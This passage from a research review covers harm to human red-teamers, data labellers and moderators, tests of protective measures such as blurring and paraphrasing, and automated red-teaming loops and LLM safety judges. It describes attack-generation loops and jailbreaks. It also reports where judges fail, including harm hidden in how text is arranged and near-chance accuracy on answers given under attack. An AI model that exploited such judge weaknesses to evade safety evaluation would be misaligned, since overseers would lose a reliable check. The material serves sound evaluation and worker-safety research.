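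Distress and negative emotions each rose by about one standard deviation. This is a large effect, but it measures how consistently people's scores rose, not how distressed they ended up. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and felt worse about their group, though the latter change was only just statistically significant. Their individual self-esteem and positive emotions didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support.

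One man tried to get the chatbot to call students like him inferior, and found himself drawing on his own experiences and presenting himself as inferior. Every attempt failed, but he still felt ashamed. His shame seems to have come mostly from writing the prompts, so his case is some of the best evidence that interactional labour is a separate source of harm. Another participant felt guilty about using other people's experiences of discrimination in a prompt.

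The work also had benefits. Some participants were proud when their attacks succeeded, even when the chatbot's answers hurt, and many saw the work as a way to protect other people. They also welcomed a rare chance to talk about discrimination. Fourteen of the 20 said that 45 minutes wasn't long enough. Some took comfort when the chatbot refused to insult them, although it meant their attack had failed.

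The study had no control group, such as people who only read the same conversations, so the researchers could not separate the effect of provoking the insults from the effect of reading them. Some of the distress may also have come from the effort of a difficult, unfamiliar task. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants who performed better felt worse for it, but the correlations they report link worse feelings to effort and frustration, not to the number of successful attacks.

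It is also unclear how long the effects lasted, because the second set of questionnaires came straight after the task, though nobody later reported continuing distress. The researchers had excluded seven applicants with possible symptoms of trauma, so the results may not apply to the people most at risk.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

An early study by the AI company Anthropic gives a more cheerful picture. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers to make text chatbots behave badly. The workers produced 38,961 attacks. The researchers consulted people who had managed moderators and then introduced several safeguards:

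- They warned workers clearly about what they might see.
- They told red-teamers to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk.
- They encouraged breaks and a personal limit on time spent with the material.
- They let people who reviewed finished conversations preview each one and skip it.
- They paid reviewers for their time, at $20 an hour or more, to avoid the pressure of quotas.

The paper concludes that red-teamers enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions. But the published survey figures come from the reviewers, who rated other people's conversations. Fifteen reviewers gave 49 responses, scoring various feelings from 0 to 4. The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "ashamed", compared with 1.73 for "attentive". The reviewers may have been reluctant to complain, because the survey came from the same researchers who supported their small group every day.

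The paper contains little about the red-teamers themselves beyond a general reference to surveys and informal feedback. The 307 who came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Paying by output in this way is close to what the advice on quotas was meant to avoid. About 50 workers produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks. People who disliked the job could stop, so enthusiastic feedback from those who carried on would be unsurprising.

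Ganguli and colleagues thought reviewing might be riskier than red-teaming, the opposite of what the theory of interactional labour might suggest. One possible reason is that their red-teamers controlled what they asked about, while the reviewers read material on topics other people had chosen. Professional red-teamers may have much less control if their employer assigns the topic.

### The people who train the classifiers

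Data labelling is more like content moderation than red-teaming is, because labellers review one item after another and don't have to provoke harmful outputs. When the items are harmful, the risks to labellers are likely to be similar to those moderators face.

In the best-known case, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled passages about sexual abuse, violence and hate speech to train a classifier for OpenAI. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm, and took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Three workers said they were expected to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions of a scene he had read. Later that year, another former worker on the project told the Guardian that he had read up to 700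 passages a day and had started to avoid people.

Four or five interviews can't show how common these problems were, but they do suggest that labelling data to build a classifier can harm the people who do it. Low pay may have made the problems worse. An interviewee in Ren and colleagues' study saw a chicken-and-egg problem, since the tools meant to protect red-teamers depend on other people's exhausting work. Another said that companies hand this labelling to huge outside teams.

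*Who Sees the Dark for AI?* (2026), a University of Washington essay that draws on testimony from data workers, argues that a clean interface may only mean the danger has moved to workers elsewhere under different contracts. This is a fair criticism of any company that counts only its own employees' exposure. But total exposure can still fall, though a few people may bear more of what remains because a classifier needs many harmful examples to learn from.

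These people may also get less help. One contract worker in Zhang and colleagues' study said the wellbeing sessions were "not for vendors". Crowdworkers may not know what they are agreeing to see. According to *Locating Risk* (2025), researchers have paid far less attention to how employers explain the risks than to the risks themselves. In response, researchers asked 29 task designers, workers and platform representatives to help design better warnings (*Worker Discretion Advised*), though warnings are less useful to workers who can't afford to turn the job down.

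Red-teaming and labelling can also be the same job. Anthropic's red-teamers saw two answers at every turn and picked the more harmful one, and the researchers used those choices to train a model that scores harm. A worker who completed five conversations of four turns each would have read 40 answers, twice as many as if each turn had produced only one.

### Is text easier to bear than images?

Some evidence suggests that reading about violence is less harmful than watching it. Ren and colleagues found that the toll was particularly heavy for people who worked with images and video, especially when they had to label graphic or pornographic material. In the virtual shock experiment, 11 participants communicated with the woman only by text after a curtain came down. They were less physically stressed than those who could still see and hear her, and all 11 gave every shock.

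Neither result settles the question. Ren and colleagues didn't measure symptoms. In the shock experiment, all six people who stopped early were among the 23 who could see and hear the woman, but there would be about a one in 13 chance of this if the six were distributed at random among the 34 participants. The experiment also compared two ways of dealing with a victim, not a written description with a picture.

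Text can cause distress. Kim and colleagues' participants worked only with text, as did the Kenyan labeller who had recurring visions. Some moderators interviewed by Spence and Bifulco found text harder than images. A fair comparison of the two would show similar people the same events in words and in pictures and follow them for months. None of these studies did this.

AI-generated pictures may show things that never happened, but they can still be hard to forget. Pendse and colleagues quote two red-teamers, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 that they would remember a dead face from their testing "for way too long". However, on a strict reading of the DSM-5, seeing an invented scene may not count as a qualifying exposure for PTSD, which could affect a diagnosis.

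## Can harmful material be made safer to look at?

Employers can try to protect people who have to look at harmful material by altering it, such as by blurring it, or by changing the job, such as by limiting hours or offering counselling. Companies already use many of these measures, but researchers have tested few of them properly, and the best experiments on altered pictures found no benefit.

### Why blurring or removing colour might help

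Colour makes people pay more attention to a picture and react to it more strongly, and people associate red with negative emotions. Blurring hides the details that tend to upset people most, such as wounds, weapons and faces. Shrinking a picture should have much the same effect, and muting a video removes any screams. None of the experiments below tested smaller pictures or muted sound.

Hiding details could also backfire. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) point out that people may imagine what they can't see. Someone who sees a blurred figure on the ground might picture a corpse when the person is only asleep.

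Early research was fairly encouraging. In *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) asked how little of an image a reviewer could see and still recognise it as objectionable. In a later experiment, *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020), some mock moderators saw clear images, some saw images with a fixed blur, and others could lift or adjust the blur. According to Lewitzka and colleagues, people who could adjust the blur with a slider were in a more positive mood afterwards than people who saw clear images, but people who saw a fixed blur were not. The benefit may therefore have come from controlling the blur, or from expecting the tool to help, rather than from seeing less.

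In 2019, Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishan tested greyscale and blurring with moderators at work. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two. Greyscale improved their positive mood, blurring made it worse, and neither changed their negative mood. The moderators found the blurring frustrating. Later papers sometimes cite this study as a success for blurring too. Lewitzka and colleagues do so at one point, although they report the opposite in their main account. Everyone saw the unaltered images first, so the improvement with greyscale could also have occurred because the second two weeks were easier.

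In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters*, Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2023) used AI to redraw violent photographs in an artistic style. Their 107 participants were mostly journalists and human rights investigators. A black-and-white drawing filter reduced negative feelings by 30 percent compared with the original photograph, and 97 percent of participants could describe what was happening. Blurring the whole picture reduced negative feelings by 26 percent, but only 7 percent could tell what it showed.

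Those two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used a different photograph for each filter. In a fairer test, participants saw the same four pictures in every style and rated how disturbing they were from 1 to 5. The drawings averaged 2.0, the fully blurred pictures 3.0, and pictures with only the worst part blurred 3.4. Participants found the drawings less disturbing even though they showed far more than the blurred pictures. One participant complained that some filters "make you imagine whatever you want".

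All the participants saw both filtered and original pictures and could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find, which may have influenced their ratings. Many also said they would eventually have to look at the original for their work. They suggested using a filter to prepare for the first viewing, or to avoid seeing the original again later. This could also suit raters, since a drawing might be enough to settle the obvious cases. However, a drawing hides how realistic an AI-generated picture is, which the rater may also have to judge.

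### Two experiments that found no benefit

Lewitzka and colleagues avoided the problem of guessing by showing each person only one version of the images. They randomly assigned 309 American crowdworkers to see clear, greyscale or blurred versions of the same 32 images. Most of the images were unpleasant, and some showed dead bodies, torture or cruelty to animals. Participants learned a set of rules based on Facebook's, then decided whether each image broke them and, if so, which one.

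The researchers measured participants' mood and anxiety before and after the task. Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind uninvited. Intrusive memories like these are a better indicator of PTSD risk than a brief change in mood.

The task made people more anxious and lowered their mood, and the format of the images made no significant difference to either. The mood and anxiety results were roughly 17 to 25 times more likely if blurring and greyscale had no effect than if they had one, although these ratios depend on the effect size expected beforehand. The blurred group had about 40 percent more intrusive memories than the group that saw clear images, but the margin of error ran from 6 percent fewer to 112 percent more.

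People who saw blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, averaging 3.8 on a four-point scale. This fits the theory that imagination undoes the benefit of blurring, but doesn't establish it, because the researchers couldn't ask the people who saw clear images the same question.

Real moderators can often choose whether to alter an image, so a second experiment let 365 people choose a format for the whole task. Seventy percent chose clear images, and about half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. People who chose blurring or greyscale had similar mood, anxiety and numbers of intrusive memories to those who chose clear images, but found the memories slightly more distressing. Still, 68 percent of those who chose greyscale said it had made the images less upsetting.

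This second experiment is weaker evidence than the first because participants chose their own groups. Those who chose altered images were probably more sensitive to begin with. If so, the blur or greyscale may have helped by reducing their reactions to the same level as everyone else's.

#### Did altering the images make people less accurate?

Blurring the images or making them grey barely changed people's accuracy. Of 14 images that clearly broke the rules, people in the first experiment correctly identified an average of 13.56 when the images were clear, 13.45 when they were blurred and 13.43 when they were grey. The figures were similar in the second experiment.

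The test was too easy for these results to show that a rater can safely work with blurred images. The researchers had replaced or adjusted any image that people couldn't identify when blurred. They also excluded 40 people from the first experiment for misjudging at least one harmless image, and 15 for missing more than three of the clear violations. If blurring caused some of those mistakes, the exclusions would have hidden it. A fairer test would use borderline images, such as one where the only sign of a violation is a small wound.

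The experiments also don't show whether blurring helps over a career. Participants spent about half an hour on the whole study, and only a few had worked as moderators. Unlike people in the 2020 experiment, they couldn't adjust the blur on each image. The experiments might also have missed a small benefit, which could matter to someone who looks at thousands of images a week. Even so, random assignment makes the first experiment much more convincing than the earlier studies, and employers shouldn't assume that a blur button protects anyone.

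### Imagining bulletproof glass

A 2017 guide for journalists from the Dart Center, an organisation that helps journalists deal with trauma, advises people to imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. Other guides have since repeated the advice. It has some basis in psychology, because people generally react less strongly to things that feel further away. A review of 100 studies found that creating this kind of psychological distance had a medium-sized effect on emotions.

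In *No evidence of protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) tested the advice on 202 crowdworkers with a similar set of images. Half had to imagine the glass, describe what it would look like in front of their own screen, and read three reminders during the task. Anxiety, on a scale from 6 to 24, rose from 9.4 to 14.2 in this group and from 9.1 to 14.3 in the group without the instruction. Mood worsened by similar amounts, and both groups averaged between nine and ten intrusive memories.

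The paper's title slightly overstates the result. Participants who imagined the glass rated their intrusive memories as less vivid, less unwanted and less intrusive, and the other five ratings differed in the same direction. With eight comparisons, one may look significant by chance, but the differences in vividness and unwantedness remain significant after a standard correction for this. A more serious problem is that only the 148 people who had intrusive memories could rate them, so the two sets of people might have differed in other ways. Imagining the glass may have made the memories a little fainter, but it didn't make them less frequent or stop people from feeling worse.

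The most likely reason is that the glass didn't create any distance. Both groups felt about equally far from the scenes in the images, and one participant said they had felt safe anyway because everything was on a computer. Other distancing techniques, such as imagining a picture moving away, might work better.

Of the 100 people who imagined the glass, 40 thought it had helped, but their anxiety rose by 6.2 points, compared with 3.7 for the other 60. The people who found the task hardest may have been the most eager to believe in the technique. An employer can't find out whether a protective measure works just by asking staff whether they like it.

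### Rotation, breaks and the right to refuse

Employers can also limit how much each person sees. Sarridis and colleagues note that researchers studying journalists who handle violent footage recommend rotating staff, but the recommendation alone doesn't show that rotation reduces harm.

Rotation spreads exposure among more people without reducing the total. If reviewing a set of images takes 40 hours a week, an employer could give the job to one person or have four people do ten hours each. If harm rises in proportion to hours, the four together suffer as much as the one would. Rotation reduces total harm only if long exposure is disproportionately damaging. Spence and DeMarco's survey offers some support for this, since only moderators who saw distressing material every day were noticeably worse off. The African survey, however, treated harm as rising steadily with exposure. Rotation could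 increase total harm if a single terrible image can make someone ill, because more people would risk seeing one.

Limits on daily hours raise a similar question, since someone else must do the remaining work unless the employer reduces it. Breaks are easier to justify on general grounds, and *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a common recommendation of seven and a half minutes after every 50 minutes of reviewing. What people do during breaks may matter. In one study it describes, watching pleasant videos between clips of car accidents reduced negative emotions. However, McDonough and colleagues report that cute or awe-inspiring pictures made experienced moderators more stressed. One proposed explanation is that years of responding to suffering leave moderators too worn out to enjoy something that calls for tenderness.

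A right to refuse certain material lets people avoid whatever they find hardest to bear. Anthropic gave its red-teamers and reviewers a version of this right in 2022, but didn't compare them with people who had no choice. The right is hard to object to ethically, but it creates practical problems. For example, colleagues who don't refuse may end up with more of the worst material, as seems to have happened to the women testing for pornography in Ren and colleagues' study.

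Raters' refusals to read some answers can also distort the evaluation. If 10 of 100 answers are violations and raters skip five of them, the measured violation rate falls from 10 percent to 5.3 percent. Evaluators can avoid this by recording which answers raters skip and sending them to someone willing to read them, or by reporting the skipped answers separately.

People need some warning before they can refuse to look at harmful material, but warnings seem to do little to reduce the distress of seeing it. McDonough and colleagues cite a study in which people who expected a warning to help them fared worse. Sarridis and colleagues summarise studies which found that the screens Instagram places over sensitive pictures deterred few people from looking, though warnings that described the picture worked better. A useful warning for raters would therefore name the kind of material, such as self-harm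 or cruelty to animals, instead of only calling it disturbing.

### A resilience programme at TaskUs

TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs moderators, runs a training programme meant to help them cope. Coaches and mental health professionals use role play, games and discussion to teach skills such as calming the nervous system. The sessions take place during paid working hours, and attendance was between 80 and 90 percent.

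Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 participants whose main job was reviewing highly graphic material. They surveyed staff four times over 18 months, but individual moderators took part for about a year, from about two months after starting work to about 14 months after.

Secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly. Among the 131 people who completed the last survey, it went from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, where scores up to 22 count as low. The results are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 2.6 points. The other measures also changed little. Burnout rose by 1.2 points on the same kind of scale, and satisfaction from helping people fell by 1.6. Resilience, which the programme was meant to build, fell by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 40.

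Because the study had no comparison group, its result for traumatic stress can't support Savio and colleagues' conclusion that the programme protects moderators. Moderators who never attended a session might have had equally stable scores, perhaps because they had already become desensitised. TaskUs also screens applicants with a psychological test meant partly to identify people at risk of harm, so its staff may have been unusually resilient from the start. The researchers compare them with moderators in other surveys, but that comparison can't separate the programme's effect from the effects of the screening or the company's working conditions.

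The first survey also came too late to be a true baseline. Spence and Bifulco's interviewees said they adjusted to the material during their first few months, so some of the TaskUs moderators may already have been affected by two months.

More than half the original group didn't complete the last survey. They may have left, chosen not to answer or not yet worked there long enough, but the researchers had no data on which. Those who did complete it had started with less traumatic stress (20.2 compared with about 21.8) and less burnout than the rest. The people most at risk may therefore be missing from the final results.

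All six researchers work for TaskUs, and the company's own ethics board, chaired by an outside academic, exempted the study from review. TaskUs has an interest in showing that its moderators are well. The moderators were also answering questions from their employer's staff, and some may have hidden their symptoms despite promises of confidentiality. These problems do not mean the results are wrong, and the researchers did report several unfavourable ones. The results show that moderators who stayed at one company for about a year did not, on average, get much worse.

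Savio and colleagues argue that a control group would have been unethical because it would have denied some moderators a safety measure, but nobody yet knows whether the programme makes moderators safer. They suggest a good alternative, which is to compare different programmes or amounts of training. An outside team could do this without leaving anyone unsupported.

### Colleagues and counsellors

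Ruth Spence's group returned to the data from its first survey in *Content moderator coping strategies*, and support from colleagues looked more promising than formal services. Eighty-three percent of the moderators talked to colleagues about things at work that distressed them, and these moderators had less distress, less secondary trauma and better wellbeing. Talking to friends or family made no detectable difference. Non-disclosure agreements may be part of the reason, and some moderators want to spare people the details.

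Moderators whose employers offered wellbeing services were also better off, but those who used the services did no better than those who didn't. Similarly, moderators who felt able to talk to a manager tended to be less distressed, but those who actually did so were no less distressed than those who didn't.

Counselling may still help despite this result. People are more likely to seek it when they are unwell, and if it brought very distressed moderators down to the average level of distress, a survey would find no difference between them and everyone else. The same problem affects the finding about colleagues, because people who are depressed often withdraw from others. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't establish whether the distress came first.

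The study offers some clues about what a good service might need. About a fifth of moderators had concerns about confidentiality, and just under a fifth thought the service didn't understand the pressures of their job. Both groups were more distressed than other moderators but no less likely to use the service. The researchers suggest that generic counselling may not suit people who need to talk about child abuse or torture. Good attendance also may not mean that a service is effective. Attendance at TaskUs was excellent, but moderators' resilience still fell slightly.

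These findings matter for raters who work alone, as many crowdworkers do, because they may have no colleagues to talk to and no employer who offers counselling. A confidential group for people on the same project would be cheap to set up and is a reasonable precaution, though nobody has shown that it prevents illness.

### Can a language model soften text?

Softening text means changing the words. A language model could replace insults with milder ones, hide the name of the group under attack, or summarise an answer so that the rater never reads the original.

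Park and colleagues tested two of these ideas on 80 people in South Korea, who acted as moderators for a fictional news site. Each person judged 100 comments, half of which were hate speech. One group saw the original comments. For a second group, the researchers covered up the target of each comment, and for a third they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to paraphrase the offensive words. A fourth group saw comments with both changes but could click to reveal the original wording.

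Everyone felt worse and more tired afterwards, and the changes made no significant difference to this. On a scale from −24 to 24, mood fell from 12.0 to 2.0 among people who read the originals and from 10.4 to −0.3 among those who had all the features. Yet 75 percent of the people who rated the paraphrasing agreed that it had protected their wellbeing.

People also took longer to judge the paraphrased comments, about 26 minutes compared with 18 for the originals, partly because they tried to work out the original wording. The extra time and effort may have cancelled out any benefit from the milder language. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

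People in all four groups were about equally accurate at deciding whether to keep or delete a comment, scoring between 75 and 80 percent. They correctly deleted 62 percent of the hateful comments when they saw the originals, 54 percent when the target was hidden, 67 percent with paraphrasing and 71 percent when they could reveal the original. Park and colleagues describe the higher figures as a slight improvement, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

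The test conditions were also easier for the software than real work would be. People had already marked the offensive words, and the researchers picked the three best paraphrases of each comment out of ten. Even then, some participants later regretted keeping comments because the changes had hidden a slur. Someone also had to read all the original comments to prepare the softened versions, and the method would not protect evaluators if they had to do the same.

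The most worrying result for AI evaluation is that people rated altered hate speech as less severe than the original. Those who read the original gave it an average of 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.6 or 3.7 for those who saw altered versions. The difference remained even when people could reveal the original. This may not matter to a moderator who only has to keep or delete a comment. But raters for benchmarks such as *Pluralis* grade how bad an answer is, so softening the answers would make a model look safer than it is. Evaluators could correct for the difference if it were constant, but a paraphrase probably changes a crude insult more than a politely worded argument for violence.

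Nobody seems to have tested softened material on people who rate chatbot answers. These answers are often much longer than news comments, and the harm may lie in a single sentence or in the advice as a whole. A summary could leave out the harmful sentence without the rater knowing. A proper test would give some raters the original answers and others the softened ones, then compare the two groups' grades and symptoms over several months.

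Such a tool would also be of limited use. To soften an answer, a model first has to work out which parts are harmful and how harmful they are. A model that can do this reliably could probably judge the answer itself.

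## Can machines find and grade harmful outputs in place of people?

Machines can do much of the finding of harmful outputs, at a scale people could never match, but grading those outputs is harder. On fairly ordinary answers, good automated judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. They do much worse on answers a model gave under attack, on answers in some languages, and on harms that are a matter of degree.

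### The automated loop

Developers used to rely on people to write tests, which was expensive and limited the variety of prompts. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the questions instead. A chatbot answered them, and a classifier trained to detect offensive content scored the answers. This method found tens of thousands of offensive answers. By comparison, the crowdworkers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues that year made fewer than 40,000 attempts to provoke harmful answers, including those that failed.

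The process can run once through a long list of prompts, or it can run in a loop. In a loop, one model proposes prompts, the tested model answers them, a judge scores the answers for harm, and the scores guide the next prompts. Some systems show the prompt-writing model its earlier attempts and their scores and ask it to improve on them. Others use reinforcement learning, which trains the model to write more prompts like those that scored well.

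Loops tend to become repetitive because, once one kind of prompt works, the easiest way to earn another high score is to reuse it with small changes. The loop then produces more harmful answers without revealing a new weakness. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) counters this by also rewarding prompts that differ from earlier ones, and several other methods do something similar. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the variety of attacks as well as their success rate.

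The loop also magnifies the judge's mistakes, because it rewards a prompt whenever the judge scores the answer as harmful, even if the judge is wrong. In one example from the curiosity paper, the chatbot was asked how to tell whether a cat is a good friend. It replied that cats can't be friends with humans because they aren't sentient, and the classifier acting as judge gave this a 99 percent probability of being toxic. A loop that learns from such scores will produce more prompts like this one.

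### Do machines find what people find?

Automated approaches had a higher success rate than people on most of the red-teaming challenges studied in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025). They did best on challenges that required systematic searching. People sometimes did better when a challenge required creative reasoning or a new approach.

The curiosity paper reports a more lopsided result. None of its human participants got the chatbot to give an answer that the classifier rated more than 50 percent likely to be toxic. The paper treats this as evidence of automation's strength, but the participants had no special training, and the scores came from the same classifier that flagged the cat answer. A loop can learn what triggers a particular classifier, which a person trying to provoke real abuse has no reason to do.

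Machines can also invent attack methods. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that chooses from a library of such methods. It succeeded 75 percent of the time with methods designed by people, 78 percent with its own, and either 82 or 86 percent with the two combined (the paper gives both figures). Combining them improved the result, so the system's methods were more than copies of the human ones.

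Claims about coverage need more care because they depend on a predefined list of harms. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by counting how many of six threat categories a system triggers. It measures novelty by how far a prompt is from known examples and the patterns in public benchmarks. A system could score perfectly on coverage and still miss a harm outside the six categories, and an unusual prompt may only expose a familiar weakness. The South Korean students in Kim and colleagues' study knew from experience which insults about their universities would hurt, but a system working from a general list of hazards might never try them.

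Automation reduces one kind of exposure, since people no longer have to think like an abuser to write the prompts. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, used language models to write prompts for this reason, but found that safety training made many models poor at writing them and at judging the answers, particularly in languages with little training data.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had the same problem when they used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to adapt test questions to different countries. The model adapted questions about topics such as finance but often refused when they concerned violence, self-harm or crime. The researchers wrote those versions by hand, which exposed them to the material that automation was supposed to spare people. Developers can avoid this by training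 a model specifically to generate attacks, as OpenAI has done, but few academic teams could do the same.

People also have to check what the machine finds. In the *Learning-Based* study, experts audited a sample of the reported weaknesses to estimate how many were false alarms. An automated loop can produce thousands of harmful answers overnight, compared with perhaps a few dozen a day from a person writing prompts by hand. If evaluators check a fixed share of these answers, automation could increase the amount of harmful material that people read.

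### Two kinds of automated judge

The crudest automated judges only search for stock refusal phrases. Better ones are either classifiers trained on labelled examples or general language models that follow written instructions.

OpenAI offers developers a free trained classifier that accepts text and images. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm.

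A language model used as a judge receives a policy, the user's request, the answer and a scale or set of labels. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) includes a typical set of instructions. The judge must decide whether the answer provides what the user requested, even inside a fictional story. If the answer opens with a disclaimer and then supplies the harmful content, the judge must count it as an answer, not a refusal.

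Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a stern letter to the squirrels raiding a bird feeder, and the chatbot writes: "Final warning, squirrels. Touch those seeds again and I will destroy you." A classifier compares the wording with patterns learned from thousands of labelled examples, many of them real threats. It might return 0.7 for violence and almost nothing for the other categories. Evaluators who count anything above 0.5 as a violation would flag the letter. They could raise the threshold, which would let some real threats through, or retrain the classifier on more jokes.

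A language model might be given a policy that forbids threats against people and a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe). Because it also receives the request, it can take into account that a threatening letter targets a group of squirrels, and might score it 1. If the policy forbade "threats of violence" without mentioning people, the same model might score it 3. Evaluators can correct this by editing a sentence of the policy, which is much easier than retraining a classifier, but a careless edit can unintentionally change thousands of scores.

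Three systems from 2023 and 2024 still serve as reference points. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained to classify prompts and answers under a list of hazards that developers can change. HarmBench provides a standard set of harmful requests and a classifier that checks whether an answer fulfils the request. StrongREJECT addresses "empty" successes, in which a model agrees to a harmful request but provides nothing useful, by grading how much usable harmful content an answer contains.

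Newer classifiers have largely overtaken them. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes WildGuard, which separately detects harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals, and Qwen3Guard, which covers many languages and sorts content into three classes instead of two. Meta's Llama Guard is now in its fourth version. The two kinds of judge have also started to merge. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is built for safety classification and takes its policy as written text.

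### How often do judges agree with people?

A simple percentage can make a useless judge look excellent. If 95 of 100 answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe will agree with people 95 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For the judge that calls everything safe, both are 0.95, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Krippendorff's alpha is similar and can handle more than two raters.

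A language model judge can't be expected to agree perfectly with human raters (an alpha of 1), because the raters don't agree perfectly with each other. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users who are delusional or in distress, human raters agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.77 on one safety measure. Three language models agreed with the human scores almost as closely, at 0.74 to 0.76. The models did much worse on empathy, with alphas from 0.17 to 0.57.

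In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two language models acting as judges agreed with three human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with each other. Kappa between judges and people was 0.74 for whether a final answer was unsafe. A judge can agree with raters more than they agree with each other if each rater has their own quirks and the judge stays close to the average. The test used only 80 examples. A judge that matches the agreement between people can still be worse than a panel of them, because different people's mistakes partly cancel out, while a judge will probably repeat the same mistake on every similar answer.

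Agreement is usually higher on whether an answer is harmful than on how harmful it is. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tested models in Indian languages, found higher agreement when it reduced the scores to safe or unsafe. Machine judges may also be stricter or more lenient than people. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with people on 98.2 percent of safe labels but applied a stricter standard to unsafe ones.

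#### Differences between languages

The broadest comparison comes from a joint exercise by government AI institutes and offices in Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two models in ten languages and had people check a language model's verdicts on the answers. The judge and the human raters disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu, 10.6 percent in Mandarin, 8.9 percent in Farsi, 8.3 percent in French and 6.7 percent in Korean. The rate was 5 percent or lower in English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili.

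A shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation, since the judge did worse in Japanese than in Kiswahili. Each language had its own small group of raters, so some of the variation may come from the raters. The tests also differed, because the Cantonese one left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every other language except English.

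Some answers don't have a single correct label. The Cantonese raters judged the answers from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe that copyright, but what it asked for was legal in Canada. The raters complained that the judge did not account for regional context.

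*IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's verdicts on 3,000 answers in South Asian languages with those of 18 bilingual raters. Kappa averaged 0.63 across languages and 0.64 across categories of harm, which is respectable agreement but well short of making GPT-4o interchangeable with the raters. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as calling an unsafe answer ambiguous, raised kappa slightly, to 0.67.

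#### Differences between kinds of harm

Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six language models judge the same answers in English and in five translations. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, but a judge that changes its verdict when an answer is translated must be wrong at least once, unless the translation changed the meaning. On questions about violence, self-harm and crime, agreement across languages on the safety verdict (alpha) ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. On questions about regulated fields such as finance, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 among the five judges whose verdicts varied. The sixth, GPT-4o-mini, gave every answer in this group the same verdict, so its verdicts were perfectly consistent but could not help an evaluator tell safe answers from harmful ones.

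The paper concludes that judges are more reliable on overt harms such as violence. But the tested model refused most of the violent requests, and refusals are easy to recognise in any language, so the judges might have been less consistent if the model had given more harmful answers. On financial advice, the judges disagreed partly about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges were more lenient. A more specific policy might have resolved this disagreement.

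Yang and colleagues tested seven automated judges on Chinese questions and answers. No judge was best at both catching unsafe answers and avoiding false alarms, and all seven missed more unsafe answers when the harmful message was hidden in the arrangement of the text. The reference labels came mainly from other models, with three experts auditing samples, so the results partly measure how well machines agree with other machines.

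Outsiders know least about the classifiers that detect new CSAM. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish a rigorous analysis of accuracy. OpenAI now lists a model card for its own CSAM image classifier on its *Deployment safety* page.

#### Answers given under attack

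The most pessimistic results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four models in five ways, from plain requests to automated methods that try thousands of variations. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges did only slightly better than that on average.

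This is much worse than the agreement in the other studies, and the choice of answers explains some of the gap. To save labour, people labelled only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. The harmless answers in the set were therefore ones that this judge had wrongly flagged, and the set lacked the obvious refusals that make up most of an ordinary test. The study shows that judges perform poorly on hard cases, but it doesn't show that they perform at chance in general. It also can't show how much harm the first judge missed, because nobody read the answers it hadn't flagged.

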